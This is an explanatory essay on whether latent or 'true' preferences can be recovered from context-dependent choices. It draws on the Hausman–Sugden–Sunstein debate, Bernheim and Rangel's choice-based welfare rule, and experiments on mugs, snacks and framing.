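# Whether a person's true preferences can be recovered from choices that depend on context

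## Why context makes preferences hard to infer

A preference is a ranking of one thing above another, such as tea above coffee. Economists cannot observe preferences directly, so they usually infer them from choices. They use these inferred preferences to predict what people will do and to judge whether a policy would make them better or worse off. But a person may choose tea when a menu lists tea first and coffee when it lists coffee first. Those two choices imply opposite rankings of the same drinks.

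In economics, a person's *revealed preference* is the ranking that their actual choices imply. Their *latent preference*, or true preference, is the ranking assumed to underlie those choices, which they would reveal if they chose without error. A *context* is any feature of a choice situation that affects the choice but seems irrelevant to how good the options are. A *frame* is a context created by how the options are presented.

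Many behavioural economists treat context-dependent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. The philosopher Daniel Hausman named this approach preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that it assumes there is a rational agent inside each person and takes that agent's rationality for granted. If they are right, there may sometimes be no true preference for a policy maker to satisfy.

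### From choices to rankings

Hausman (2023), in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, sets out the textbook model of choice. A person ranks the alternatives, constraints such as prices or empty shelves rule some of them out, and the person chooses the highest-ranked option that remains. A shopper who likes bread best, then bananas, then apples will buy a banana if the bread is sold out. An economist who sees only the purchase can use the model to infer that the shopper ranks bananas at least as high as apples, because the shopper took a banana when apples were available.

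In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, which would free economics from reference to mental states. This required choices to be consistent, a condition economists now express as the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a person chooses *x* from a set that also contains *y*, then the person never chooses *y* and rejects *x* from a set that contains both. A shopper who takes a banana from a bowl of bananas and apples, and later takes only an apple from a bowl of bananas, apples and pears, has broken the rule. When choices from every set obey it, economists can construct a complete and transitive ranking from them.

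A ranking is *complete* if, for every pair of options, it places one above the other or ranks them equally. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a person cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Their ranking is incomplete because they don't judge the two equally bad either.

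Preferences are *transitive* if anyone who prefers one option to a second, and the second to a third, also prefers the first to the third. The usual argument for requiring transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. She has A, and pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She ends up with the stamp she started with and has lost thirty cents.

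Economists also assume, often without stating it, that preferences are *context-independent*, or the same in every context. A diner who prefers soup to salad when soup is listed first on the menu should still prefer soup when salad is listed first. The weak axiom already rules out choosing only soup from these two dishes on one occasion and only salad on another.

People's preferences can be context-independent even if their choices respond to circumstances. Hausman would choose differently between coffee and beer at seven in the morning than on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn, but beer at breakfast and beer after mowing are different options. Economists handle such cases by including everything that matters to the person in the description of each option.

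That remedy can be overused. Suppose someone prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. If "*x* when the alternative is *y*" and "*x* when the alternative is *z*" count as two different options, the cycle disappears, and every other inconsistency can be removed in the same way. The philosopher John Broome, whom Hausman cites, proposes that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Somebody therefore has to judge which differences are good reasons for a preference before any choice can count as inconsistent. Calling the order of a menu a "context", for example, assumes that the order is not a good reason to prefer one option to another.

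Beliefs make preferences hard to infer even when context plays no part. At the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo drinks poison beside a Juliet who is still alive. Hausman points out that if choice defines preference, Romeo preferred death to eloping with her. But he thought she was dead. Choices are evidence of preferences only when combined with assumptions about what the chooser believes. A wrong belief can at least be checked against the facts, such as whether Juliet is alive. In the experiments that follow, the participants had the relevant facts, and their choices still changed with context.

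### Mugs, snacks and a disease

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, randomly divided 77 students at Simon Fraser University into three groups. "Sellers" received a coffee mug and said whether they would sell it at each of a series of prices up to $9.25. "Choosers" got no mug and said, for each of these amounts, whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. "Buyers" said whether they would pay each amount for a mug. The median valuation was $7.12 among sellers, $3.12 among choosers and $2.87 among buyers. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 117 students at the University of British Columbia and left the price tags on the mugs, the medians were $7.00 for sellers, $3.50 for choosers and $2.00 for buyers.

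The important comparison is between sellers and choosers, because at a price of $5 both go home with either a mug or $5. The only difference is that the seller already holds the mug and thinks of parting with it as a loss, and people tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. Confusion about the rules or a habit of haggling would be another possible explanation, but Kahneman and his co-authors controlled for both. In four related experiments, they also ran markets in tokens that the experimenters would redeem for a set sum. Trade in tokens reached 91 percent of the volume that economic theory predicts, while trade in ordinary goods such as mugs and pens reached only 31 percent.

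Being given a mug is a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much. But as Infante and colleagues observe, this leaves open whether the sellers' valuation of $7.12 is too high or the choosers' $3.12 is too low. One could argue for the choosers' figure because they have not been influenced by being given anything and the buyers nearly agree with them, though agreement across most contexts is not evidence about value. One could equally argue that the sellers, who have the mug, better appreciate what it would be like to go without it. Kahneman and colleagues took the gap to be a real effect of ownership on what people prefer, and did not treat either figure as an error.

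In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) found that hunger produced a similar gap in a field experiment with 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam. They offered each person a free snack for delivery a week later, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most people would be hungrier. The healthy snacks were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and coated nuts. Half of the employees ordered after lunch and half late in the afternoon, so the two order times and two delivery times made four groups of 50.

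| Delivery a week later | Ordered in the late afternoon (hungrier) | Ordered after lunch (less hungry) |
|---|---|---|
| Late afternoon | 78% unhealthy | 56% unhealthy |
| After lunch | 44% unhealthy | 26% unhealthy |

The difference between the rows makes sense, because people who expect to be hungry may well want something more filling. The difference between the columns is harder to defend, because being hungry when ordering raised the share of unhealthy orders by about 20 percentage points, even though people will get hungry and eat many times before the snack arrives.

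We can't simply trust the orders of people who are as hungry when they order as they will be when they eat, even though they can consult their present appetite. In the experiment's second stage, the researchers came back after a week and, without mentioning the earlier orders, let everyone pick any snack. Of the 99 people who had ordered fruit, about 70 now took something unhealthy, while only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. Most of the fruit-orderers switched even in the two groups whose hunger was the same on both occasions. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after a last cigarette, in that they knew what they would crave and wanted their future selves to resist it. The data fit this reading, in which the plan was the true preference and the later choice was weakness, but they also fit the reading that these people never much wanted to carry out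 the plan. The fact that fruit is healthier doesn't settle the matter, because the question is what they preferred, not what was good for them.

In the mug and snack studies, something about the chooser changed, even if it was only what they held or how hungry they were. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, changed only the wording. They asked 152 students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it. One would save 200 people. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose the certain programme. Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under the certain programme, 400 people would die. Under the risky one, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three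 chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the certain programme.

Each student answered only one version, so none gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students (72 minus 22 percent) would have chosen differently had they read the other version.

The versions may not be quite equivalent, because "200 people will be saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated. DeKay and Dou (2024) traced such effects partly to mismatched descriptions. But DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, found that a framing effect remains after the mismatch is removed.

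Here, too, both programmes save 200 people on average, so a sensible person could favour either the certainty or the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman compare frames to viewpoints on a landscape. The relative height of two mountains should not seem to reverse when the observer moves, and neither should a preference. The comparison explains well why reversals look like errors, but it depends on preferences being like heights. A surveyor can measure a mountain's height independently of viewpoint, while nobody has a comparable way to measure preferences.

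Some options can be ranked independently of what the person choosing thinks. Infante and colleagues mention household energy markets where rival suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Hardly anyone would object to calling that a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked by price. There is no similar ranking for keeping a mug or eating a Mars bar. Asking people how happy each option makes them would not provide one, because judgements of happiness also change with what people are attending to.

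### The cafeteria

Somebody often has to choose the context. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) imagine a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line, whether it is fruit or cake. The director could arrange the food to make customers best off, to make them as fat as possible, or to try to give them what they would choose on their own, or could arrange it at random.

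The last policy is hard to carry out, though it sounds the most respectful and Sunstein and Thaler think opponents of paternalism would want it. The food has to stand in some order, even if a random one, and each order produces its own pattern of sales. The director can therefore never observe what customers would take without any arrangement. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that where the arrangement has a significant effect, the customers' true "preferences" do not formally exist. They recommend the first policy, as part of a wider programme for steering people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise.

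Their conclusion about preferences goes further than the sales figures allow. One customer may firmly prefer fruit and take cake only because she did not notice the fruit at the back. Another may have no settled preference and take whatever he sees first. Both buy cake when cake is in front and fruit when fruit is in front, so a director who looks only at the sales figures cannot tell them apart.

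### Two separate questions

The woman's case raises the question of recovery, which is whether an observer could ever discover people's latent preferences from what they do, if those preferences exist. The man may have no ranking to discover, so his case raises the question of existence, which is whether people have context-independent preferences beneath their context-dependent choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction between kinds of incomplete preference. Sometimes a person who appears to have a gap in their preferences has a complete ranking that reflection or observation could bring out. In other cases, the person could fill the gap in several ways and nothing yet determines which, or could not fill it at all.

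The mugs show why recovery is difficult even for someone who takes existence for granted. Treat the two medians as the valuations of a single person with a latent value *v* for the mug. Selling shifts the stated value by some amount *s*, and choosing shifts it by *c*:

*v* + *s* = 7.12

*v* + *c* = 3.12

Subtracting one line from the other gives *s* − *c* = 4.00, and the data determine only this difference. The latent value *v* could be $3.12 if selling inflates the figure by $4, $7.12 if choosing deflates it by $4, or $5 if both contexts distort it. Data from more mugs and more students would make the estimate of the $4 gap more precise but would not narrow down *v*. That requires an assumption about *s* or *c*, and therefore about what counts as an error.

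Failure to recover *v* would not prove that *v* does not exist. It is easier to make the opposite mistake and conclude that *v* exists because one has an estimate of it. An economist who writes down the two equations has already assumed that *v* exists, and any further assumption about the errors will produce a number for it, even if the person never had such a value.

The first step in inferring a latent preference from context-dependent choices is to define that preference. The second is to deal with error, either by setting aside mistaken choices and ranking the options by the rest, or by modelling the error and correcting for it. The third is to check whether the choices fit only one preference. Whether the preference exists is a separate question, which researchers can investigate by asking whether flawless reasoning would lead a person to a single ranking, and by observing whether people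 correct their own inconsistent choices when they have the chance. If choices still depend on context after all this, people like the cafeteria director need some other basis for their decisions. An AI system that learns values from people's choices must follow the same steps.

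## Define the preference to be recovered

To define a latent preference, one has to say what choosing without error means. Sunstein and Thaler wrote in 2003 that people sometimes make decisions they would reverse if they had full information, unlimited powers of reasoning and perfect willpower. In *Nudge* (2008), they added full attention to these conditions.

Each condition corresponds to a kind of mistake. The cafeteria customer who did not notice the fruit lacked attention. A man who eats a high-fat diet for years may lack information about its effect on his heart. Someone comparing dozens of prescription drug plans may lack the ability to work out which would suit her. A dieter who resolves to skip dessert and then orders it lacks self-control.

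A nudge steers people towards one option by changing how the options are presented, without removing the others. In *Nudge*, Sunstein and Thaler want choice architects, who decide how to present options, to use corrections to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves".

Researchers can sometimes ask people for that judgement directly. Sunstein and Thaler describe a study in which Benartzi and Thaler asked employees to bring in a statement of their retirement investments, then showed them the spread of retirement incomes they could expect from three unlabelled portfolios. One was the employee's own, and the other two copied their colleagues' average and median choices. Only 20 percent preferred their own portfolio to the median one.

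The employees did the ranking here, so "as judged by themselves" has a clear meaning. But they gave two answers, one when they first invested and one when they saw the income charts. Counting the second as their real judgement assumes that the charts provide the better context, which is plausible because retirement income is what people are saving for.

### Preferences that "do not formally exist"

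This aim is hard to reconcile with Sunstein and Thaler's remark that the cafeteria customers' true "preferences" do not formally exist, because a director cannot satisfy a preference that a customer does not have. Infante and colleagues suggest that the remark is about revealed preferences. Customers who buy whatever comes first have no consistent revealed preferences, but they might still have latent ones.

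This removes the contradiction, but Sunstein and Thaler made stronger claims in the same article. Discussing pension plans with different payouts and risks, they write that people may understand the options and still have no well-defined preference for or against a slightly riskier plan. These people have made no errors, so correcting errors would not reveal their preference.

A study by Jones-Lee and Loomes of what people would pay for safer motor vehicles has been cited as evidence that people often lack settled values. The researchers showed each person a sum of money, starting at £25 for some and £75 for others, and moved it up or down until the person had identified the least and the most they might be willing to pay. For a reduction of 4 in 100,000 in the annual risk of death, the minimum given by the group that started at £75 (£232) was higher than the maximum given by the group that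 started at £25 (£149).

Participants could give a wide range if they were uncertain, but the two groups' ranges still did not overlap. Like the cafeteria's sales figures, these results do not show whether people had no settled value for the reduction in risk or had one but gave answers far from it because of the first number they saw.

In 2003 Sunstein and Thaler proposed that planners measure the costs and benefits of outcomes directly, instead of relying on what people say they would pay. They could therefore leave open whether people have a judgement that does not change with the way options are displayed. *Nudge* put more weight on the choosers' own judgement, so the question then mattered a good deal.

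### Where the words come from

In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the source of the term "purification", Hausman recommends that economists "purify people's preferences of mistake and distortion" before using them to appraise policies.

Infante and colleagues borrowed the word "latent" from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had used it as a criticism. In 1996 the economist Charles Plott proposed the "discovered preference hypothesis". According to Sugden's *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024), Plott held that everyone has coherent preferences, but that biases may hide them when a task is unfamiliar. Plott thought that with enough practice and enough at stake, people come to make choices that reflect those preferences.

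Kahneman replied that Plott assumed people were rational underneath even when they did not behave rationally, and used psychology only to explain the lapses. He compared this to studying illusions while taking accurate vision for granted. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, so the illusion helps explain how they judge distance in general, including when they get it right. By the same reasoning, an economist who uses psychology to explain why choices vary with context must also use it to explain how anyone could choose without being affected by context.

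### Hausman's definition

Plott and Kahneman argued about whether people have coherent preferences. Hausman defines a preference as a total subjective comparative evaluation. Under this definition, which Infante and colleagues quote, Jill prefers *x* to *y* if she ranks *x* above *y* after considering everything she thinks is relevant to how much she values them.

A preference in Hausman's sense is comparative because it ranks one thing against another, and subjective because the ranking depends on how much Jill values them. It is total because it includes everything she considers relevant. In ordinary speech, Jill might say that she would prefer the cake but will have the fruit because she promised a friend to eat better. In Hausman's sense, she prefers the fruit. Economists need the total ranking because they assume that preferences determine choices. If Jill's promise affected her choice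 but not her preference, they could not predict the choice from the preference.

The word "evaluation" matters most for purification because Hausman thinks preferences are more like judgements than feelings. A judgement can be mistaken if someone reaches it carelessly or from false beliefs, whereas it would be odd to call a craving for cake mistaken. Hausman lists overconfidence, inertia, inattention, conformity and addiction among the flaws that distort preferences.

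The definition also supports some of the usual assumptions about rational preferences. Jill's preferences must be transitive, because "more valuable than" is a transitive relation. And if she agrees that the cake's position on the counter is irrelevant, she cannot judge that cake is more valuable than fruit, all things considered, only when the cake is at the front.

Completeness is different, because Jill may think about everything relevant and still be unable to rank the two options. Hausman accepts this, and says only that preferences must be complete to settle every choice. He has since conceded, as Thoma notes in *Reply to Hausman* (2023), that the constraints of decision theory are idealisations. So even if an economist removed every error from Jill's reasoning, her ranking might still have gaps.

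Hausman also denies that satisfying someone's preferences, even informed and rational ones, is the same as improving their welfare, meaning how well their life goes for them. A mother might prefer, without error, that her daughter take the last seat in a lifeboat. Giving the daughter the seat satisfies the mother's preference but does not make the mother's life go better.

Hausman still thinks preferences are usually good evidence about welfare, because people tend to choose partly by what they reasonably believe will benefit them. He thinks purification improves that evidence. An economist could therefore recover Jill's true preference exactly and still be wrong about what would be good for her.

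### What the programme assumes

In a reply to Hausman, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, list four properties of the programme they are criticising, which they call behavioural welfare economics:

1. Economists apply it where people's choices depend on features of the context that have little or no apparent relevance to their interests or welfare.
2. Its standard is the satisfaction of latent preferences, which are those a person would reveal in the absence of errors caused by limited attention, information, cognitive ability or self-control.
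3. Latent preferences express the person's own judgements about their interests or welfare. They need not follow objective facts, such as the person's wealth or health, or feelings such as pleasure.
4. In the cases where economists apply the programme, latent preferences are context-independent.

The critics use "inner rational agent" to mean only the capacity, implied by these properties, to form context-independent judgements by reasoning without error. They do not claim that any economist believes people have a second person inside them. They also accept that Hausman does not endorse the whole programme, since he does not treat preference satisfaction as decisive for welfare.

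The programme requires latent preferences to be context-independent because a choice architect has to compare contexts. If a customer's latent preference were for whichever of fruit or cake was in front, either arrangement would satisfy the corresponding preference, and the director would have no reason to choose one over the other.

Latent preferences are defined subjectively so that the person's own judgement counts. Infante and colleagues describe a parent who limits how much chocolate a two-year-old eats. The parent is acting for the child's good, but the child is not making a mistake, because it wants the chocolate and really does enjoy it. Advocates of nudging want to claim something more respectful about adults, that they would agree with the change if they reasoned well. If the standard were health, a cafeteria director could look up which foods are healthiest and would have no reason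 to ask what the customers would choose with perfect self-control.

These two requirements are hard to meet together. A ranking of energy tariffs by price is the same in every context because the prices are, but nothing outside the person keeps a subjective ranking fixed. Anyone who claims that a person has a fixed subjective ranking must therefore assume that the person could reach it by some process of reasoning. The critics object that no one has described this process.

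Hausman's *On the Econ within* (2016) sorts the objections of Infante and colleagues into three: purified preferences have no psychological basis, there is little evidence for claims about them, and policies should make it easier for people to choose instead of trying to satisfy such preferences. Infante and colleagues reply that their main conclusion is more basic than a lack of evidence. They see no general reason to expect that context-independent latent preferences exist. Beck's *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (2022) argues that distinguishing kinds of rationality can advance the dispute.

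Although Kahneman criticized Plott, he sided with Sunstein and Thaler. In 2015 emails that Sugden has published, he argued that people's choices depend on context, but that people also prefer some contexts for choosing over others. He thought most people would say they are more truly themselves when they are calm and have time to reflect. A person's true preference would then be the one they express in the context they consider best for choosing. Kahneman added that this "true self" need not be fully consistent and would have no answer to some questions.

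Sugden replied that when the true self endorses one context over the others, it has a context-independent preference in that case, which is all he and his co-authors meant by a latent preference. The two agreed on this but still disagreed about how often people have a stable view of their true selves. Their exchange makes the definition less demanding, because a latent preference can exist for some choices and not others. Someone could have one about how much to save but none about which snack to eat.

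### Better off, as judged by themselves

Thaler has complained that critics ignore the phrase "as judged by themselves". In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, Sugden (2016) argues that Thaler and Sunstein use it in two senses.

In one sense, a person's true preference is for the option they judge better at the time, even as they choose another. Thaler once put out a bowl of cashews before dinner, saw his guests filling up on them, and took the bowl to the kitchen. The guests thanked him, because they had wanted to stop eating and had found it hard.

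In the other sense, the judgement is the one the person would make if fully informed and rational. The man with the high-fat diet thinks he is eating sensibly. He may be wrong, but until his heart attack only the experts think so. Sugden accepts that the cashew story fits the phrase, but thinks such cases are much rarer than Sunstein and Thaler need. He imagines asking an overweight woman why she chooses cake against medical advice. She might say that she can't resist it. Or she might say that her grandparents were fat and lived to a great age, or that the experts keep changing their minds. Sugden guesses that most people would give a reason like the last two, without admitting any error.

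Sunstein (2017) replied in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* by separating three kinds of cases. In the first, people have clear preferences before the nudge. In one example, Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medication but sometimes forgets, so his doctor texts him reminders, which he is glad to get. Sunstein compared such nudges to a GPS, which finds a route to the destination the driver has chosen.

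Sugden agrees with Sunstein about Luke but objects to how he describes the case. Sunstein's wording suggests that a nudge may replace an earlier preference with a later one. Sugden thinks a nudge changes the context in which someone chooses but not their preferences, which may depend on context. He thinks Luke's case is easy because Luke wants to take the medicine in every context. Sugden's account seems better, because a wish that Luke had at breakfast and lost by lunch would also have come before the text message, but it would be a poor guide to what he wants.

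The second class consists of problems of self-control. Ted smokes, wishes he had never started and has been unable to quit. When the government requires graphic pictures of disease on cigarette packets, he cannot bear to look at them, so he quits smoking and is glad he did. Both writers think the nudge makes Ted better off by his own judgment, but they disagree about how many people are like him.

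Sunstein asked about 200 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, whether they had any self-control issue. Seventy percent said they did, though most of them agreed only "somewhat". Sugden points out that the question covered every part of life and any issue "large or small", and that it began by telling people that many others believe they have such an issue, which is itself a nudge. He would rather count the people who use devices to restrain themselves. A British betting firm let its 2.7 million online users lock their accounts temporarily, and they locked about 3,000 a week.

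That is one account in 900 each week, but the figure does not refute Sunstein's. Many of the firm's customers may have no trouble with gambling, and those who do may lack the self-control to press the button. The survey shows that people readily admit to some weakness of will, but not that they see any particular choice, such as eating a slice of cake at lunch, as an example of it.

In the third class, the nudge produces the preference. Suppose Mary can have a cheap health insurance plan with limited cover, called Bronze, or a more expensive one with fuller cover, called Gold. She prefers whichever plan the choice architect makes the default, meaning the plan she gets unless she asks for another. She has no wish to switch and will judge that she is better off with that plan.

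Sunstein concedes that the phrase does not tell the choice architect which default to set. It would rule out a plan that Mary came to dislike. But if she would come to like either of two plans and has no existing preference between them, he sees no way to choose without asking directly which is better for her welfare.

Sugden doubts that even her contentment can be relied on. In another of Sunstein's cases, Thomas agrees to an operation after his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing it. Sunstein supposes that Thomas will be happy with his decision. Sugden replies that shortly before the operation, Thomas might read a medical website that stresses the risks, and wish he had refused. His judgement after the nudge depends on context, just as his choice did. Sugden concludes that a choice architect who wants to follow people's own judgements needs a way to decide between those they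 make in different contexts, and that this is why Sunstein and Thaler need latent preferences.

### Sunstein's answer

Sunstein does not accept that he needs to assume context-independent latent preferences. He and Sugden returned to the subject in 2021, after Sunstein had sketched an approach to policy inspired by the economist Friedrich Hayek. It would give authority to the choices people make when they are informed and free of bias, and Sunstein offered five questions for identifying such choices. Sugden (2021), in *How Hayekian is Sunstein's behavioral economics?*, replied that this was a familiar approach under a new name, and that talk of bias and error makes sense only if people have such preferences.

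In *‘Come on, man!’ On errors, choice, and Hayekian behavioral economics*, Sunstein (2021) answered that he had no idea what "latent preferences" meant and had never used the term. If he buys an apple thinking it is an orange, he has made an error, and no one needs a theory of latent preferences to say so. He added that the Hayekian approach was not his own. His standard is human welfare. He thinks respecting people's choices usually promotes welfare, but he gives welfare priority when the two conflict. He grants that philosophers disagree about what welfare is.

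Sunstein is right about the vocabulary. His 2017 article mentions latent preferences only when discussing Sugden's argument, and critics use the term for what they think the definition in *Nudge* implies. The apple example also shows that we can easily identify some errors without attributing a complete ranking to anyone, because we only need to know that the buyer wanted an orange and that the fruit is an apple.

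But the example relies on the buyer wanting an orange, and Mary has no corresponding wish. She can know everything about both plans and still prefer whichever one she has, so she has no false belief to correct. If Sunstein's standard is welfare, he can say that one plan is better for her without finding out which she truly prefers. He would then need evidence about how her life would go under each plan, and that evidence could favour Gold even if she had no true preference.

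## Set aside mistaken choices and rank by the rest

A mistaken choice is poor evidence of what a person prefers. An economist can therefore try to recover the person's latent preferences by discarding the mistaken choices and ranking the options by the rest. Unlike modelling the error, this method doesn't require the economist to explain how each mistake came about. The economist must still have a way to recognise mistakes without already knowing what the person prefers.

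Mistaken choices are sometimes easy to identify, as when a household overpays for identical electricity or Sunstein's shopper mistakes an apple for an orange. It is harder to identify a mistake when a cafeteria customer takes whichever of fruit or cake is in front, because the customer may know exactly what both are.

### What counts as a mistake

Sunstein's five questions for finding choices that deserve authority cover both easy and hard cases:

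1. What do people choose if they choose consistently, whatever the frame?
2. What do informed people choose?
3. What do people choose if they choose actively, instead of leaving a default in place?
4. What do people choose when they are free of present bias (giving extra weight to immediate rewards) or unrealistic optimism?
5. What do people choose when they take a broad view and their attention is not limited?

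An observer can often find out whether a shopper knew or noticed something. Present bias is harder to classify as a mistake, because calling it a bias assumes that people are right when they plan ahead and wrong when the moment comes. In 2016, the economist Douglas Bernheim objected that one could equally say that people over-intellectualise their plans and that happiness comes from living in the moment. He wondered whether economists who always favour the long view are successful workaholics who think everyone else should be like them. He made an exception for drug addiction, because there is evidence that addictive drugs disrupt the brain's system for learning which cues predict rewards.

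It can be hard to establish even whether people have paid attention. In 2012 two car makers admitted that they had overstated the fuel economy of some of their models, and the official ratings of those models suddenly fell. Gillingham and co-authors used the resulting change in prices to estimate that buyers valued each extra dollar of future fuel costs at only 15 to 38 cents. Sunstein attributed this mainly to inattention. Sugden replied in *How Hayekian is Sunstein’s behavioral economics?* that buyers may also go by their experience of similar cars, think that they drive more economically than most, or distrust ratings that have just turned out to be wrong. Sunstein called this a clever way to explain the evidence away and said that someone should test it. Sugden offered no data, but prices alone cannot show whether buyers were inattentive, because an attentive buyer who distrusts the ratings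 would react as little as an inattentive one.

Many economists define a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences. Bernheim points out that this is circular if they also infer true preferences from the choices that are not mistakes. He proposes calling a choice a mistake only if the person misunderstood the options or their consequences, in a way that conflicts with the information available to them, and chooses differently from the same options when they do understand.

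In his example, Norma has to choose between a closed red box of apples and a closed yellow box of pears. She looked inside both earlier, but now misremembers the pears as bananas. She likes bananas better than apples, so she takes the yellow box. If she would take the red box after looking again, her choice was a mistake. But if she also likes pears better than apples, her choice was not a mistake, even though she made it for the wrong reason.

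Norma cares about the boxes only as a means of getting fruit. Bernheim argues that behavioural economists have found many errors in people's judgements about means, but none in their judgements about what they want for its own sake. If Norma knows what apples and pears are like and prefers apples, an economist who thinks she should prefer pears simply disagrees with her.

Regret alone does not show that Norma made a mistake. If she opens the yellow box and says she would have been happier with apples, she may have changed her mind. If she says she forgot that the box held pears and would otherwise have picked the red one, she has given evidence for both conditions. Bernheim also suggests testing whether people understand a concept the choice depends on, or studying what they notice and remember. For example, eye-tracking might show that voters overlook names far down a ballot.

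These requirements can rule out explanations that seem natural. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that shoppers buy less when price tags include sales tax than when stores add it at the till, and they treated the choices made without the tax on the tag as mistakes. Bernheim thinks they did not prove this, because their own survey found that shoppers knew about the tax. Seeing the tax on the tag might instead make people think about giving money to the government, which would change how they feel about the purchase without correcting a false belief.

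By the same standard, economists would have to keep most of the choices in the mug and snack experiments. Students know what a mug is whether or not they own one. Someone who orders a chocolate bar while hungry might misunderstand the consequences by wrongly expecting to be just as hungry next week. But an economist could not infer that from the order and would need evidence, such as the person's own forecast.

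### Never chosen when the other is available

Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed ranking options by the choices that remain. Under their rule, one option is better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the remaining choices are all consistent, the rule gives the same ranking as ordinary revealed preference.

Suppose a cafeteria sells fruit, cake and yoghurt. A regular customer, Ana, takes one item each day, and her choices depend on what is on sale and what is in front:

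| On sale | Fruit in front | Cake in front | Yoghurt in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit and cake | Fruit | Cake | – |
| Fruit and yoghurt | Fruit | – | Fruit |
| Cake and yoghurt | – | Cake | Yoghurt |
| All three | Fruit | Cake | Fruit |

Before any choices are removed, the rule ranks only one pair. Ana never takes yoghurt when fruit is available, so the rule ranks fruit above yoghurt. She sometimes chooses fruit over cake and sometimes cake over fruit, so the rule does not rank those two. It does not rank cake and yoghurt either.

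Now suppose the cake stand is tall enough to hide the fruit behind it. If a cashier asks Ana what was on sale, she leaves out the fruit, and if he points it out, she swaps her cake for it. She misunderstood her options and chooses differently once she understands them, so she made a mistake both times she took cake when fruit was available. Once the economist removes these two choices from the table, she never takes cake when fruit is available in the choices that remain, so fruit is better for her than cake.

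Cake and yoghurt remain unranked. Ana saw both each time and took whichever was in front, without believing anything false. If the fruit runs out, the director cannot tell from her choices whether to put the cake or the yoghurt in front.

This leaves Ana's ranking incomplete, like that of the person who could not compare the pyramids with the giant panda. An incomplete ranking is different from a tie. If cake and yoghurt were equally good for her, adding a free biscuit to the cake should make it the better option, but she might still take the yoghurt when it is in front.

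Bernheim proves that no other rule meets three requirements:

- The ranking must contain no cycles, so that every menu has at least one option that no other option beats.
- If a person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, *x* must rank above *y*.
- If a person chooses *y* from a menu in the remaining data, nothing else on that menu may rank above *y*. Otherwise the choice would be a mistake, and the economist should already have removed it.

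Any acceptable ranking must place *x* above *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. It cannot place *x* above *y* in any other case, because the person would then have chosen *y* at least once from a menu that contained something better. These are exactly the comparisons that Bernheim and Rangel's rule gives, and they cannot form a cycle as long as the data include a choice from every possible menu. Suppose the rule ranked apples above pears, pears above bananas and bananas above apples. The person could then choose nothing from a bowl of all three, because each fruit is never chosen when the one ranked above it is available.

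When the options include sums of money, the rule gives a range for what an item is worth to someone. Bernheim imagines a man whose lowest selling price for two football tickets varies with the frame, but only between $50 and $60, so the tickets are worth between $50 and $60 to him. If the median valuations of sellers and choosers in the mug experiment belonged to one person, the mug would be worth between $3.12 and $7.12 to that person. Buying it for them at $2 would be worthwhile and buying it at $8 would not, but at $5 the rule gives no answer. Evidence that one of the valuations was a mistake would narrow the range.

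Choices can sometimes settle a policy question even when they are very inconsistent. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov studied default contribution rates in American workplace pension plans. So many workers keep the default that opting out seems very costly to them. This cost may be real or only apparent, but the researchers reached similar conclusions about the best default whether they counted it in full or heavily discounted it. This is because only the workers who opt out incur the cost, and on average they act as if it is much lower for them than for those who stay.

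The rule also applies to nudges. In another of Bernheim's examples, Norman knows little about finance and would save nothing for retirement if left alone. Advertisements showing happy pensioners on cruise ships would persuade him to save 10 percent of his income, though they would teach him nothing. Suppose an adviser explains the consequences without recommending anything. Norman then chooses to save 8 percent, but he would choose 10 percent if the only alternative were nothing. In that case, the advertisements make him better off by his own standard. The hard part is finding an adviser who can explain the consequences without influencing how much they matter to Norman.

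Bernheim thinks people usually weigh the different parts of their experience only when they have to make a choice or answer a question, and may do it differently each time. He calls true preferences, meaning a ranking that exists before the choice, a fiction that may be useful in models. He therefore does not claim that the rule uncovers a complete ranking in anyone's head, and the gaps in Ana's ranking might be permanent.

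*Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim 2008) gives a further reason to rank options by choices instead of trying to infer the aims behind them. Suppose a man always splits a prize fairly with his partner because he would feel guilty if he kept it all. He might still be happier if someone else gave him the whole prize, because he would not feel guilty. His choices could not reveal this, since he would be responsible for the result even if he chose to let someone else decide. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, the fair split is better for him because he always chooses it.

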